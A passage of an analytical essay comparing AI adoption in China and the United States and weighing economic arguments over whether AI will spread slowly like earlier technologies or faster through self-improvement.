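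Much of the plan concerns the weaknesses Ding found in China, especially among small firms and in the supply of ordinary engineers. The State Council wants to develop companies that sell ready-made models and agents as a service, build shared testing sites for particular industries, and make standardised computing power cheap to rent. It calls for AI education at every level and training in AI skills, and encourages universities to give course credit for contributing to open-source projects. Officials are supposed to tolerate some failed trials, which matters if hospital or factory managers fear being punished when an experiment fails.

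The targets are less helpful than they look because the State Council does not define the penetration rate, which could be a share of people, households or firms. It counts cars, phones, computers, home appliances and wearables as smart devices. If buying a new phone with a built-in assistant counts as adoption, China could pass 70 per cent without many workplaces changing how they operate. By a similar standard, the Taftville mill had electrified by 1895, although it had only a single motor in the basement.

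A later plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which CSET has translated into English, is more specific about factories. It includes a commitment to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, presumably so that other manufacturers can copy them. Whether those manufacturers do so depends on how closely their machines, records and staff resemble those of the benchmark enterprises.

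AI is also prominent in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The draft mentioned it more than 50 times, according to Flanders-China's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. In Euclera's English translation, the planners promise better AI chips, new degree subjects in AI and more lending to manufacturers that upgrade their digital systems. They want shared facilities for training "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines, and faster sales of humanoid robots. They also want universities to let small firms use university inventions before paying for them.

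The plan's main digital target, however, is for the core digital industries, which make digital products and services, to grow from 10.5 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. This is closer to what a leading-sector theorist would track. A furniture maker that used AI to halve its waste would contribute almost nothing to it. The planners also want total factor productivity to "rise steadily", but they set no numerical target.

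### Cheap models, robots and willing users

China's advantage may come more from low prices than from government plans. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the USCC, describes how most Chinese laboratories release open-weight models and charge far less than foreign competitors for access to high-end products. A firm can train an open-weight model further on its own records. Luong thinks this creates a loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. The paper also describes a second loop, in which the use of AI in factories produces data for better models. By March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. This shows how easy the models are to adapt, but people anywhere in the world can post a version, and many versions may have hardly any users.

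China's big internet companies have promoted AI heavily. During the 2026 Spring Festival holiday, Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu built their chatbots into cash giveaways, online shopping and the country's most-watched television gala, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Tencent's Yuanbao passed 50 million daily users. In March, millions of people connected Chinese models to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, to automate everyday tasks. A Council on Foreign Relations article on these companies treats China as ahead in deploying agents domestically. It quotes OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who now works at OpenAI, as saying that some American companies might fire an employee for using the program, while in many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw".

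Both episodes are better evidence that people tried AI than that they kept using it. People who open a chatbot to collect a holiday gift may not return, and employees who fear for their jobs will use an agent whether or not it helps them. Still, people have to try a tool before they use it regularly, and China seems able to get hundreds of millions of people to try one within weeks.

China also has more developers building AI for factories than the United States does. RAND, an American research organisation, compared 1,181 companies that develop AI in the two countries. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that only about a fifth of the companies in each country build foundation models. The rest mostly make products for particular tasks and industries. American developers concentrate more on software, health care, science and cybersecurity, and Chinese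 ones more on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. The comparison does not measure how many factories have bought these products, but Chinese manufacturers probably have more suppliers to choose from.

China's clearest lead is in industrial robots. According to CSIS, China had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, while the United States had 393,700. The gap is still widening, as China is deploying robots at nearly nine times the American rate, according to Futurism's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Ding's judgement that Chinese firms were slow to adopt robots now looks out of date.

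The size of China's lead in robots depends on whether they are counted in total, per person or per factory worker. Because China has about four times as many people as the United States, its lead per person is small, at about 1.4 robots per thousand people against 1.2. Robots per factory worker would be a better measure of how far industry has automated. But China has far more factory workers, and estimates of their number differ so much that the choice of estimate could decide which country ranks higher. Most industrial robots also repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI. The figures show that Chinese manufacturers are willing to rebuild production lines around new machines, which is a good sign for AI adoption, but they don't measure AI use.

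Public attitudes may also help China. International surveys have generally found people in China more trusting of AI than Americans, and a hospital or bank can introduce AI more easily if its patients or customers welcome it. But trust is only indirect evidence of adoption. People may give cautious answers where the government promotes AI, and many Americans who distrust AI still use it at work.

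### What firms report

The US Census Bureau runs the main official survey of AI use by American firms. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). One employee drafting letters with a chatbot could be enough for a yes, so the survey counts any recent use, however limited.

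In September 2023 only 3.7 per cent of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent did, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent, although firms had probably changed very little in the meantime. On the broader question, the share has since grown from 17.3 per cent to 24.6 per cent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

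Larger firms are more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of the six most recent surveys, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 per cent in each size group below 50 employees. Figures from later surveys may not be comparable, because on 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking firms about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

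Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, has an index that counts a business as an AI adopter if it paid an AI company. More than half did so in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That is about twice the Census figure, even though the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. The gap probably exists because Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses.

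Neither measure shows how much a firm uses AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives are not the heaviest users in most companies, and a programmer might use AI all day. Still, the survey gives good reason not to treat a high adoption rate as a sign that firms have reorganised.

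China's nearest official equivalent covers only manufacturers. People's Daily reports in *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) that more than 30 per cent of manufacturers above the official size threshold were using AI by June 2026. The threshold is normally annual revenue of 20 million yuan, a little under $3 million, so the figure leaves out small workshops. The newspaper says AI is now used in design, production, quality inspection and maintenance, but it doesn't say how much or how recently a firm must have used AI to be counted.

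American firms with 50 to 99 employees reported 27.9 per cent and those with 100 to 249 reported 33.5 per cent, which is about the same as the Chinese figure. These are fairer comparisons than the American average of 24.6 per cent, which would make China look further ahead than it is, because most American businesses are small and the Chinese figure excludes small ones. Even these figures compare Chinese manufacturers with American firms of every kind, including software companies and restaurants. They are therefore weak evidence that the two countries are level, but they do not support the view that either is far ahead.

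### Counting users

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). This figure, the largest in the debate, comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a body close to the government. The Chinese-language version of the article, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026), describes it as an estimate. The figure supports the claim that most people in China have at least tried AI, but it does not separate those who asked one question from those who rely on it daily.

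CNNIC found that 76 per cent of China's AI users asked it questions, 47.8 per cent worked on images or video, and 32.5 per cent made work summaries, meeting notes or presentations, according to People's Daily. With 700 million users, that last share is nearly 230 million people, or about one in six of the population. That is a huge number of people using AI for office work, though writing meeting notes is a light use compared with redesigning a production process.

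Estimates from American companies are much lower. In November 2025, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute put the share of working-age people using AI at 15.4 per cent in China and 26.3 per cent in the United States. CSIS converts these shares into about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. CNNIC's total for China is more than four times Microsoft's, and seven months of growth is unlikely to explain the difference.

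Microsoft estimates AI use from activity on its own products, then adjusts for its market share and for internet access. Many people in China reach AI through a phone and a Chinese app such as Yuanbao, so the estimate for China depends mostly on the adjustment. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so their reports on who uses ChatGPT or Claude can't show how common AI is there. Ramp's index can't show this either, because it tracks payments by Ramp's own customers, mostly to American providers. A world map based on any of these sources will understate AI use in China.

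Rankings based on other services can err in the opposite direction. The six most-used models on one international ranking were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%*. Such a ranking covers only one service's customers, so it leaves out most people who use ChatGPT or a chatbot built into a Chinese app. It also classifies models by their developers' location, which does not show where the users are.

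Very few sources count both countries by a single method. The table gives the main ones, all from CSIS.

| Source and date | Who or what it counts | United States | China | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% | Any use, including trials |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | People who regularly use AI for work | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | Regular use, of unknown depth |
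| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 26.3% | 15.4% | Any use, probably too low for China |
| Robot counts, 2024 | Industrial robots in operation | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | Installed machines, mostly without AI |

SAS and Coleman Parkes found China well ahead in the share of organisations using generative AI, but the United States ahead in the share that had fully implemented it. This fits Ding's suspicion that Chinese firms try new tools quickly but take longer to build them into their work. The US lead was small, however, and adoption may have changed in the two years since the survey.

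The McKinsey totals combine people who use AI only for work with those who also use it privately. In Greater China, which usually includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, 25 per cent of respondents used AI regularly for work only and 31 per cent for both work and private purposes. In North America the figures were 15 and 42 per cent. North American respondents were therefore more likely to use AI for both purposes, but the overall rates of use at work were almost the same.

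### Cloud services, spending and the shortage of chips

The United States has a clearer lead in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than half of the world market, and CSIS still describes China's rate of cloud adoption as relatively low, which agrees with the 2018 figures Ding used. A firm without the cloud can still download an open-weight model, but it has to find chips and people to run it. Cloud use is therefore a better measure of how ready firms are for AI than of what they have done with it.

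China also trails the United States in AI investment, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. Investment mostly pays for laboratories and data centres, so it measures the building of AI more than its use. Customer spending tracks use more closely, but it understates Chinese use because prices in China are low. If Chinese firms paid a tenth of the American price for each task, the same amount of use would cost them only a tenth as much.

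A shortage of chips may limit China's use of AI as well as its ability to train models, because every use of a model also requires chips. A short answer takes little computing power, but an agent that spends an hour writing software calls on the model repeatedly, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that running agents is expensive. A country with too few chips can therefore give hundreds of millions of people a chatbot and still struggle to give most office workers an agent that runs all day. Such a shortage would not reduce CNNIC's count of users.

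In February 2025, soon after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling credit for its programming interface for nearly three weeks because it was short of server capacity. Such a sudden rush of customers might strain any company, but American rivals could more easily have bought or rented extra chips, since export controls kept the best ones from DeepSeek.

Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, which suggests that the constraint is general. With four times as many people, China would have about one twenty-eighth as much computing per person. The difference in what people can use is smaller, because American data centres serve customers around the world and both countries use much of their capacity for training. Chinese developers have also worked hard on models that need less computing. Even so, it is hard to see how China could match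 American use of agents per worker with so few chips.

The shortage may be easing. China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, according to the CNNIC report that Wang describes. China has also put into service its first cluster of 100,000 AI processors that uses Chinese technology for its chips, storage, networking and cooling. If computing capacity kept growing at that rate, it would increase sevenfold in just under two years, although American capacity is growing too. Installed capacity also overstates what users get if some chips sit idle or their software is hard to use.

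### American firms that run Chinese models

Chinese models are also spreading through the American economy. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the results of an investigation they had begun in April. The chairs obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory.

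Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to the news agency IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operations for each. Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing.

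Airbnb's use of Alibaba's model is an example of diffusion capacity as Ding defines it. Airbnb's engineers fitted the model to the company's own customers and records, and any gain in productivity goes to the American economy. Airbnb also supplies the chips, so China's shortage doesn't limit this use. Alibaba may gain users, reputation and improvements from outside developers, but it earns none of the monopoly profit that an inventor should receive under leading-sector theory. CSIS points out that comparisons between the two countries credit the United States with some of the success it owes to Chinese models. That is correct for a measure of diffusion, since the origin of a technology shouldn't matter, though it would be a fault in a measure of innovation.

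Technology has also moved from the United States to China. According to the chairs' report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American frontier models and copy their abilities. This practice, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. Brookings replies that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have also made genuine innovations. If the chairs are even partly right, some of what Airbnb gets from Qwen began in an American laboratory and came back from China in a cheaper form.

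The chairs are more pessimistic, comparing the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months. That would be inconvenient but manageable for a delivery company, especially since a model it had already downloaded would keep working, though without updates. Firms that build many products on later versions face a greater risk.

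The investigation doesn't show how common such firms are, because the chairs chose the three companies for their use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the use across the economy is hard to track. A company can download a model, rename it and put it into another product without telling anyone. Spending data will miss this use, and Census figures will include it but won't show whose model a firm used.

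### Which country is ahead

Martin Chorzempa told the Hoover Institution in October 2026 that China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume. This is a milder claim than Ding's, because China could still be ahead. Chorzempa drew on an article in Ding's newsletter that calls Chinese adoption of DeepSeek "shallow, narrow, and slow". CSIS is more doubtful and finds it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion, because the surveys contradict one another.

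China leads in robot counts and in all counts of total users, including Microsoft's. The United States leads in cloud services, computing capacity, and Microsoft's estimate of the share of people who use AI, though that estimate probably understates China's share too much to settle which country is ahead. The best available figures for regular use at work and for the share of medium-sized firms that use AI are too close to show a leader. They don't show the large Chinese deficit that Ding measured in 2020, before generative AI spread.

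Totals and shares also matter for different reasons. Diffusion theory is about productivity, so for Ding the share of workers and firms using AI matters more than their number. David Kang's objection about population gives totals more weight. China's two million robots will impress someone who thinks national power follows from the size of industry more than someone who cares about output per worker.

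The most important comparison is how deeply firms in each country use AI, but nobody can make it yet because none of the surveys measures, in both countries, how many firms have changed the way they work. Yotzov and colleagues came closer by asking executives how many hours a week they used AI, but they did not survey China. Asking a representative sample of Chinese and American employees the same question, along with which tasks AI had taken over, would do more to settle the dispute than another count of users.

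## The case that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

Chinese and American firms both seem to be at an early stage with AI, so a small lead today matters less than how quickly firms anywhere can change the way they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this will take decades. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that cites Jeffrey Ding and shares much of his reasoning. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than it is now. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace at which it changes the economy, however capable it becomes.

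### Four stages between a model and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and adoption. They later divided adoption into early use by individuals and the adaptation of organisations, laws and professional habits. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, lists a separate measure and separate obstacles for each stage.

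| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same approaches |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Unreliable output, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
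| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In legal work, for example, a model that passes the bar exam has advanced only at the first stage, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A company still has to build a product that finds relevant cases without making any up. Lawyers have to learn when to trust it, and a firm that bills by the hour has to decide what to charge for a job that AI has cut to ten minutes.

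The frontier models that governments race to build belong in the first row of the table, so the American lead, which Dan Wang estimates at six to nine months, is a lead in methods. If the other stages together take twenty years, a country that completes them 10 per cent faster gains two years, which is more than the American lead. This is a version of Ding's argument and has the same weakness, because it assumes that the follower can get a model nearly as good as the leader's.

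In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave an example of slow adoption in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. The example supports the distinction between having a capability and using it, but it also shows that a product change can remove an obstacle very quickly.

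Obstacles at the last stage are usually harder to remove because many people have to act together. One example in the guide is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. The guide also argues that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job, because earlier software has already taken most of the easy gains and regulation is often what slows the rest.

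Kapoor and Narayanan have since become more explicit about how large AI's effects could be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree both with the view that superintelligence will sweep all obstacles aside and with the view that existing institutions should be protected from change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and risks to patients. They argue that analysts should start from this delay and then ask whether trials could be made faster, perhaps by testing more in computer simulations.

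Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. An AI that made the discovery in an afternoon would cut the total from twelve years to eight. A country that also halved the testing time would cut it to four. On this view, the obstacles are partly a matter of policy, and rival countries with the same AI could get very different results. The forecast that AI will spread slowly is also less certain, because a government that believed it was in a race might remove obstacles that have lasted for decades.

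Critics object to the word "normal" more than to the obstacles. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer that AI is continuous with past technologies from the claim that its effects will arrive gradually. The objection is fair, because a technology could spread slowly at first and still end up unlike anything before it. But it leaves the forecast for the next ten or twenty years mostly intact, and that period matters a great deal to governments deciding how to spend money now.

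### Why the slowest tasks hold back the rest

Economists have a more exact way to explain why a very capable AI might raise output only modestly. Imagine an insurance office that needs ten hours of work to settle a claim, in steps that must follow one another. AI makes three of those hours instantaneous. The staff now need seven hours per claim, so they can settle 10/7, or 1.43, times as many. A better AI would not help them with those three hours, which already take no time at all. In general, if AI removes a share *a* of the work:

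output afterwards ÷ output before = 1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

Removing 60 per cent of the work multiplies output by 2.5, removing 90 per cent by 10, and removing 99 per cent by 100. So the reasoning that implies small gains at first also implies enormous ones later, if AI can eventually do nearly all the work.

The economist Charles Jones calls the steps that remain "weak links". The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones's slides for the essay give the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading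 scans is only one of their tasks, and a machine that does it well can make the others more valuable.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Let *s* be the share of GDP that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and let *σ* measure how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. If AI does its tasks at no cost and without limit, then:

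output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another (*σ* = 0.3). Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so under this assumption unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. If AI took over half of all paid work, roughly a third of GDP, output would rise by a little under a fifth. Even this extreme case, in which AI does all cognitive work perfectly, seems to fall far short of an economic explosion.

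The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is the value of *σ*. At 0.5 the same AI would raise output by half, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The other is that the output of the remaining tasks stays the same, which leaves the displaced workers idle. The insurance office did better because its staff used their three free hours to settle more claims. If everyone whose task AI took over could move to other work without becoming less productive, the exponent in the formula would be 1 ÷ (1 − *σ*), and output would rise by about 78 per cent instead of 19. The true figure would probably lie between the two, because an accountant, for example, would need time to retrain as an electrician. How close a country came to the higher figure would depend a lot on how well it retrained people, which is roughly what Ding means by skill infrastructure.

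Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth might change as machines take over more tasks. If machines improve at the rate they have in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would otherwise be. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to what AI will do.

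The history behind these simulations is rather uncertain. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in an industry and estimate when each was automated, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1. In February, Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised an earlier version of the research that put the figure at about 5.

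The argument that slow tasks limit growth can be made without these numbers. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. That improvement did not speed up American growth. Perhaps each of these inventions was needed just to keep growth at 2 per cent.

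Even with steady growth of this kind, spreading a technology well matters to national power if a country that failed to adopt electricity or computers would have fallen below 2 per cent growth while its rivals kept going. A power transition depends on the difference between two countries' growth rates, which can be large even if no technology raises the growth of the leading economy. Comin and Mestieri's finding that differences in the use of technology explain much of the gap between rich and poor countries is consistent with this.

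Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks these bottlenecks largely explain why economists expect much less from AI than the people who build it. An AI researcher who expects machines to do every task within ten years has little reason to worry about bottlenecks, because none would remain.

### Share of tasks times savings

Most forecasts for the next decade use a simpler calculation:

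gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. He took the share of tasks that AI could do, kept only those that firms could profitably automate within ten years, and multiplied by the savings found in early trials. With figures close to his, if AI affects 5 per cent of the tasks in an economy, weighted by their cost, and makes them 15 per cent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year with different inputs and got 0.7 points a year, as Jones and Tonetti note. Over a decade, the first estimate adds up to less than 1 per cent and the second to about 7 per cent.

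Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest because the trials he used tested models from 2023 or earlier. He also had reason to think that the savings in those trials were too high for the economy as a whole. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that this evidence comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and that tasks more dependent on context will be harder to automate.

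In his slides, Narayanan estimates AI's effect on labour productivity from how much people actually use it. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He puts the resulting rise in productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that AI saves a quarter of the time it is used for. The sevenfold range comes from the uncertainty in the estimate of working hours.

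All these estimates leave out the gains from reorganizing work, which made electricity important. For an American factory of the 1890s, the task formula would have predicted a gain of at most about 0.75 per cent, from a smaller coal bill. Yet the electric factories that F. B. Crocker described in 1901 often produced 20 or 30 per cent more, chiefly because owners could rearrange them. The formula's prediction would have been about right for the first few years, but too low by a factor of 25 or more for the well-designed factories that came later. The formula is therefore a better guide to what AI does within existing ways of working than to what it might eventually make possible.

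### What the productivity figures show so far

American productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, grew by 2.3 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so recent growth looks strong mainly because growth before the pandemic was weak.

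AI can't explain most of this improvement. The period starts three years before ChatGPT, and few American businesses used AI even in 2023. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, so it is a poorer measure of technical progress than total factor productivity. The case for an AI boom is further weakened by manufacturing, where output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In the 1920s, by contrast, growth sped up in nearly every manufacturing industry.

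The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 put US productivity growth at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A month later the Bureau raised it to 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020, because GDP had grown faster than it first calculated (Mutikani, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). Economists expect AI spending to produce large gains, but productivity is volatile from one quarter to the next, and over the whole year it grew by 2.4 per cent. The revision alone was larger than most estimates of what AI adds in a year, so one quarter's figure isn't enough to judge whether AI has begun to matter.

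Studies of individual workers often find larger effects. For *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour. Beginners improved most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

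In 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. METR allowed AI on some of their 246 tasks and banned it on the others. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. But in a second trial, which METR reported in February 2026, programmers who had also taken part in the first were about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. Their unwillingness is evidence against the view that habits change slowly, at least among programmers.

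Gains from AI on individual tasks have so far mostly not shown up in firms' results. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on productivity.

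These findings conflict less than they seem to. Those executives averaged 1.5 hours a week with AI, just under 4 per cent of a forty-hour week. If AI saved a quarter of that time, each would gain less than 1 per cent of their working week, and few would notice so small a change in their firm's results. With so little total use, a large effect on the firm was unlikely even if every hour with AI was well spent. The evidence therefore fits the slow view, but it doesn't show that AI helps little where people use it heavily.

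### How much a billion users prove

The most obvious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people have taken up AI faster than they took up computers or the internet. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023, a year after its launch. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across all its products, or about one person in seven worldwide. By contrast, factory owners took more than twenty years to use electric motors for a quarter of their power.

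Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They are particularly scornful of a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They argue that two months is too short for anyone to rearrange their work, and that the chart compares ChatGPT with services that were bound to start slowly, such as Netflix, which required a subscription.

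Part of this reply is now out of date. The guide also pointed out that ChatGPT grew only from 100 to 200 million users in the following year. Growth then picked up, and OpenAI's total in September 2026 was six times as high. The guide's point about depth has held up better. In the medical survey it cites, most American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

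The guide explains well why AI seems to arrive so fast. Many people who first went online in the 1990s had waited years for computers to become affordable, and had learned a little at work or at a friend's house while they waited. AI has no such waiting period, so everyone has to decide immediately whether to use each new feature. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion only slightly faster overall. They may underestimate the speedup, since a worker who already has AI on a phone can start using it for work without asking the employer to buy anything. But an employee can't change a hospital's rules or a factory's layout on their own.

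Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is also limited to the economy. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, they wrote that an attacker who misuses AI doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt it.

### What would prove the slow view wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test over short periods. They wrote in the guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of it, because their forecast doesn't depend on how fast capabilities improve. When other forecasters asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. A new benchmark record or another hundred million users therefore wouldn't be evidence against their view.

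The share of working hours spent using AI would be a better test. If surveys found that it had risen from a few per cent to a third within three or four years, and that firms had reorganised jobs around AI, people would have learned and organisations would have adapted much faster than they would if AI were spreading slowly. The change might come more from new firms built around AI than from old ones, much as factory layouts designed for electric power spread when owners built new factories. An early sign would be many small new firms taking customers from established insurers or law firms.

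National statistics would take longer but be harder to dispute. By 2030, growth is barely above 2 per cent in one of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations and above 6 per cent in the other. American productivity grew 2.4 per cent over the past year, which is much closer to the slower simulation. Several years of productivity growth at 4 per cent or more in most industries, not only those that build or sell AI, would be strong evidence that the delays had shortened. Economists would still have to check how much of that growth came from data centres and other new capital and how much from using AI well.

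Observers can also watch for changes in the obstacles themselves. If regulators began to accept simulated tests and drug approval times fell from years to months, one of the best examples of a slow human process would be gone. Narayanan and Kapoor instead name self-improving AI as the development most likely to prove them wrong. They doubt that even this would be enough, because the same hospitals, courts and regulators would still slow the spread of a better model.

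## The case that transformative AI would break the historical pattern

Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and regulators to slow the spread of AI even if it learns to improve itself. People who expect transformative AI reply that steam and electricity are poor guides, because AI can do things that no earlier technology could. AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors. They can also help with their own adoption by writing the software that connects them to a hospital's records, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. Anyone with a model's files and enough chips can start a thousand copies in an afternoon, which nobody could do with power stations. An AI company can also keep its strongest model for its own use, while Edison had to sell electricity to earn anything from it.

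Only some of the ways AI might break the historical pattern favour the country that invents it. Self-improvement and secrecy would help a leader stay ahead. But easy copying also helps followers, and AI that does engineers' work would help most where engineers are scarce. So even if AI is unlike any earlier technology, a country that copies well could still win.

### How AI research could speed itself up

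Researchers often measure progress in AI software by how much computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. If a new method halves the computing, software efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means software efficiency doubled about every nine months.

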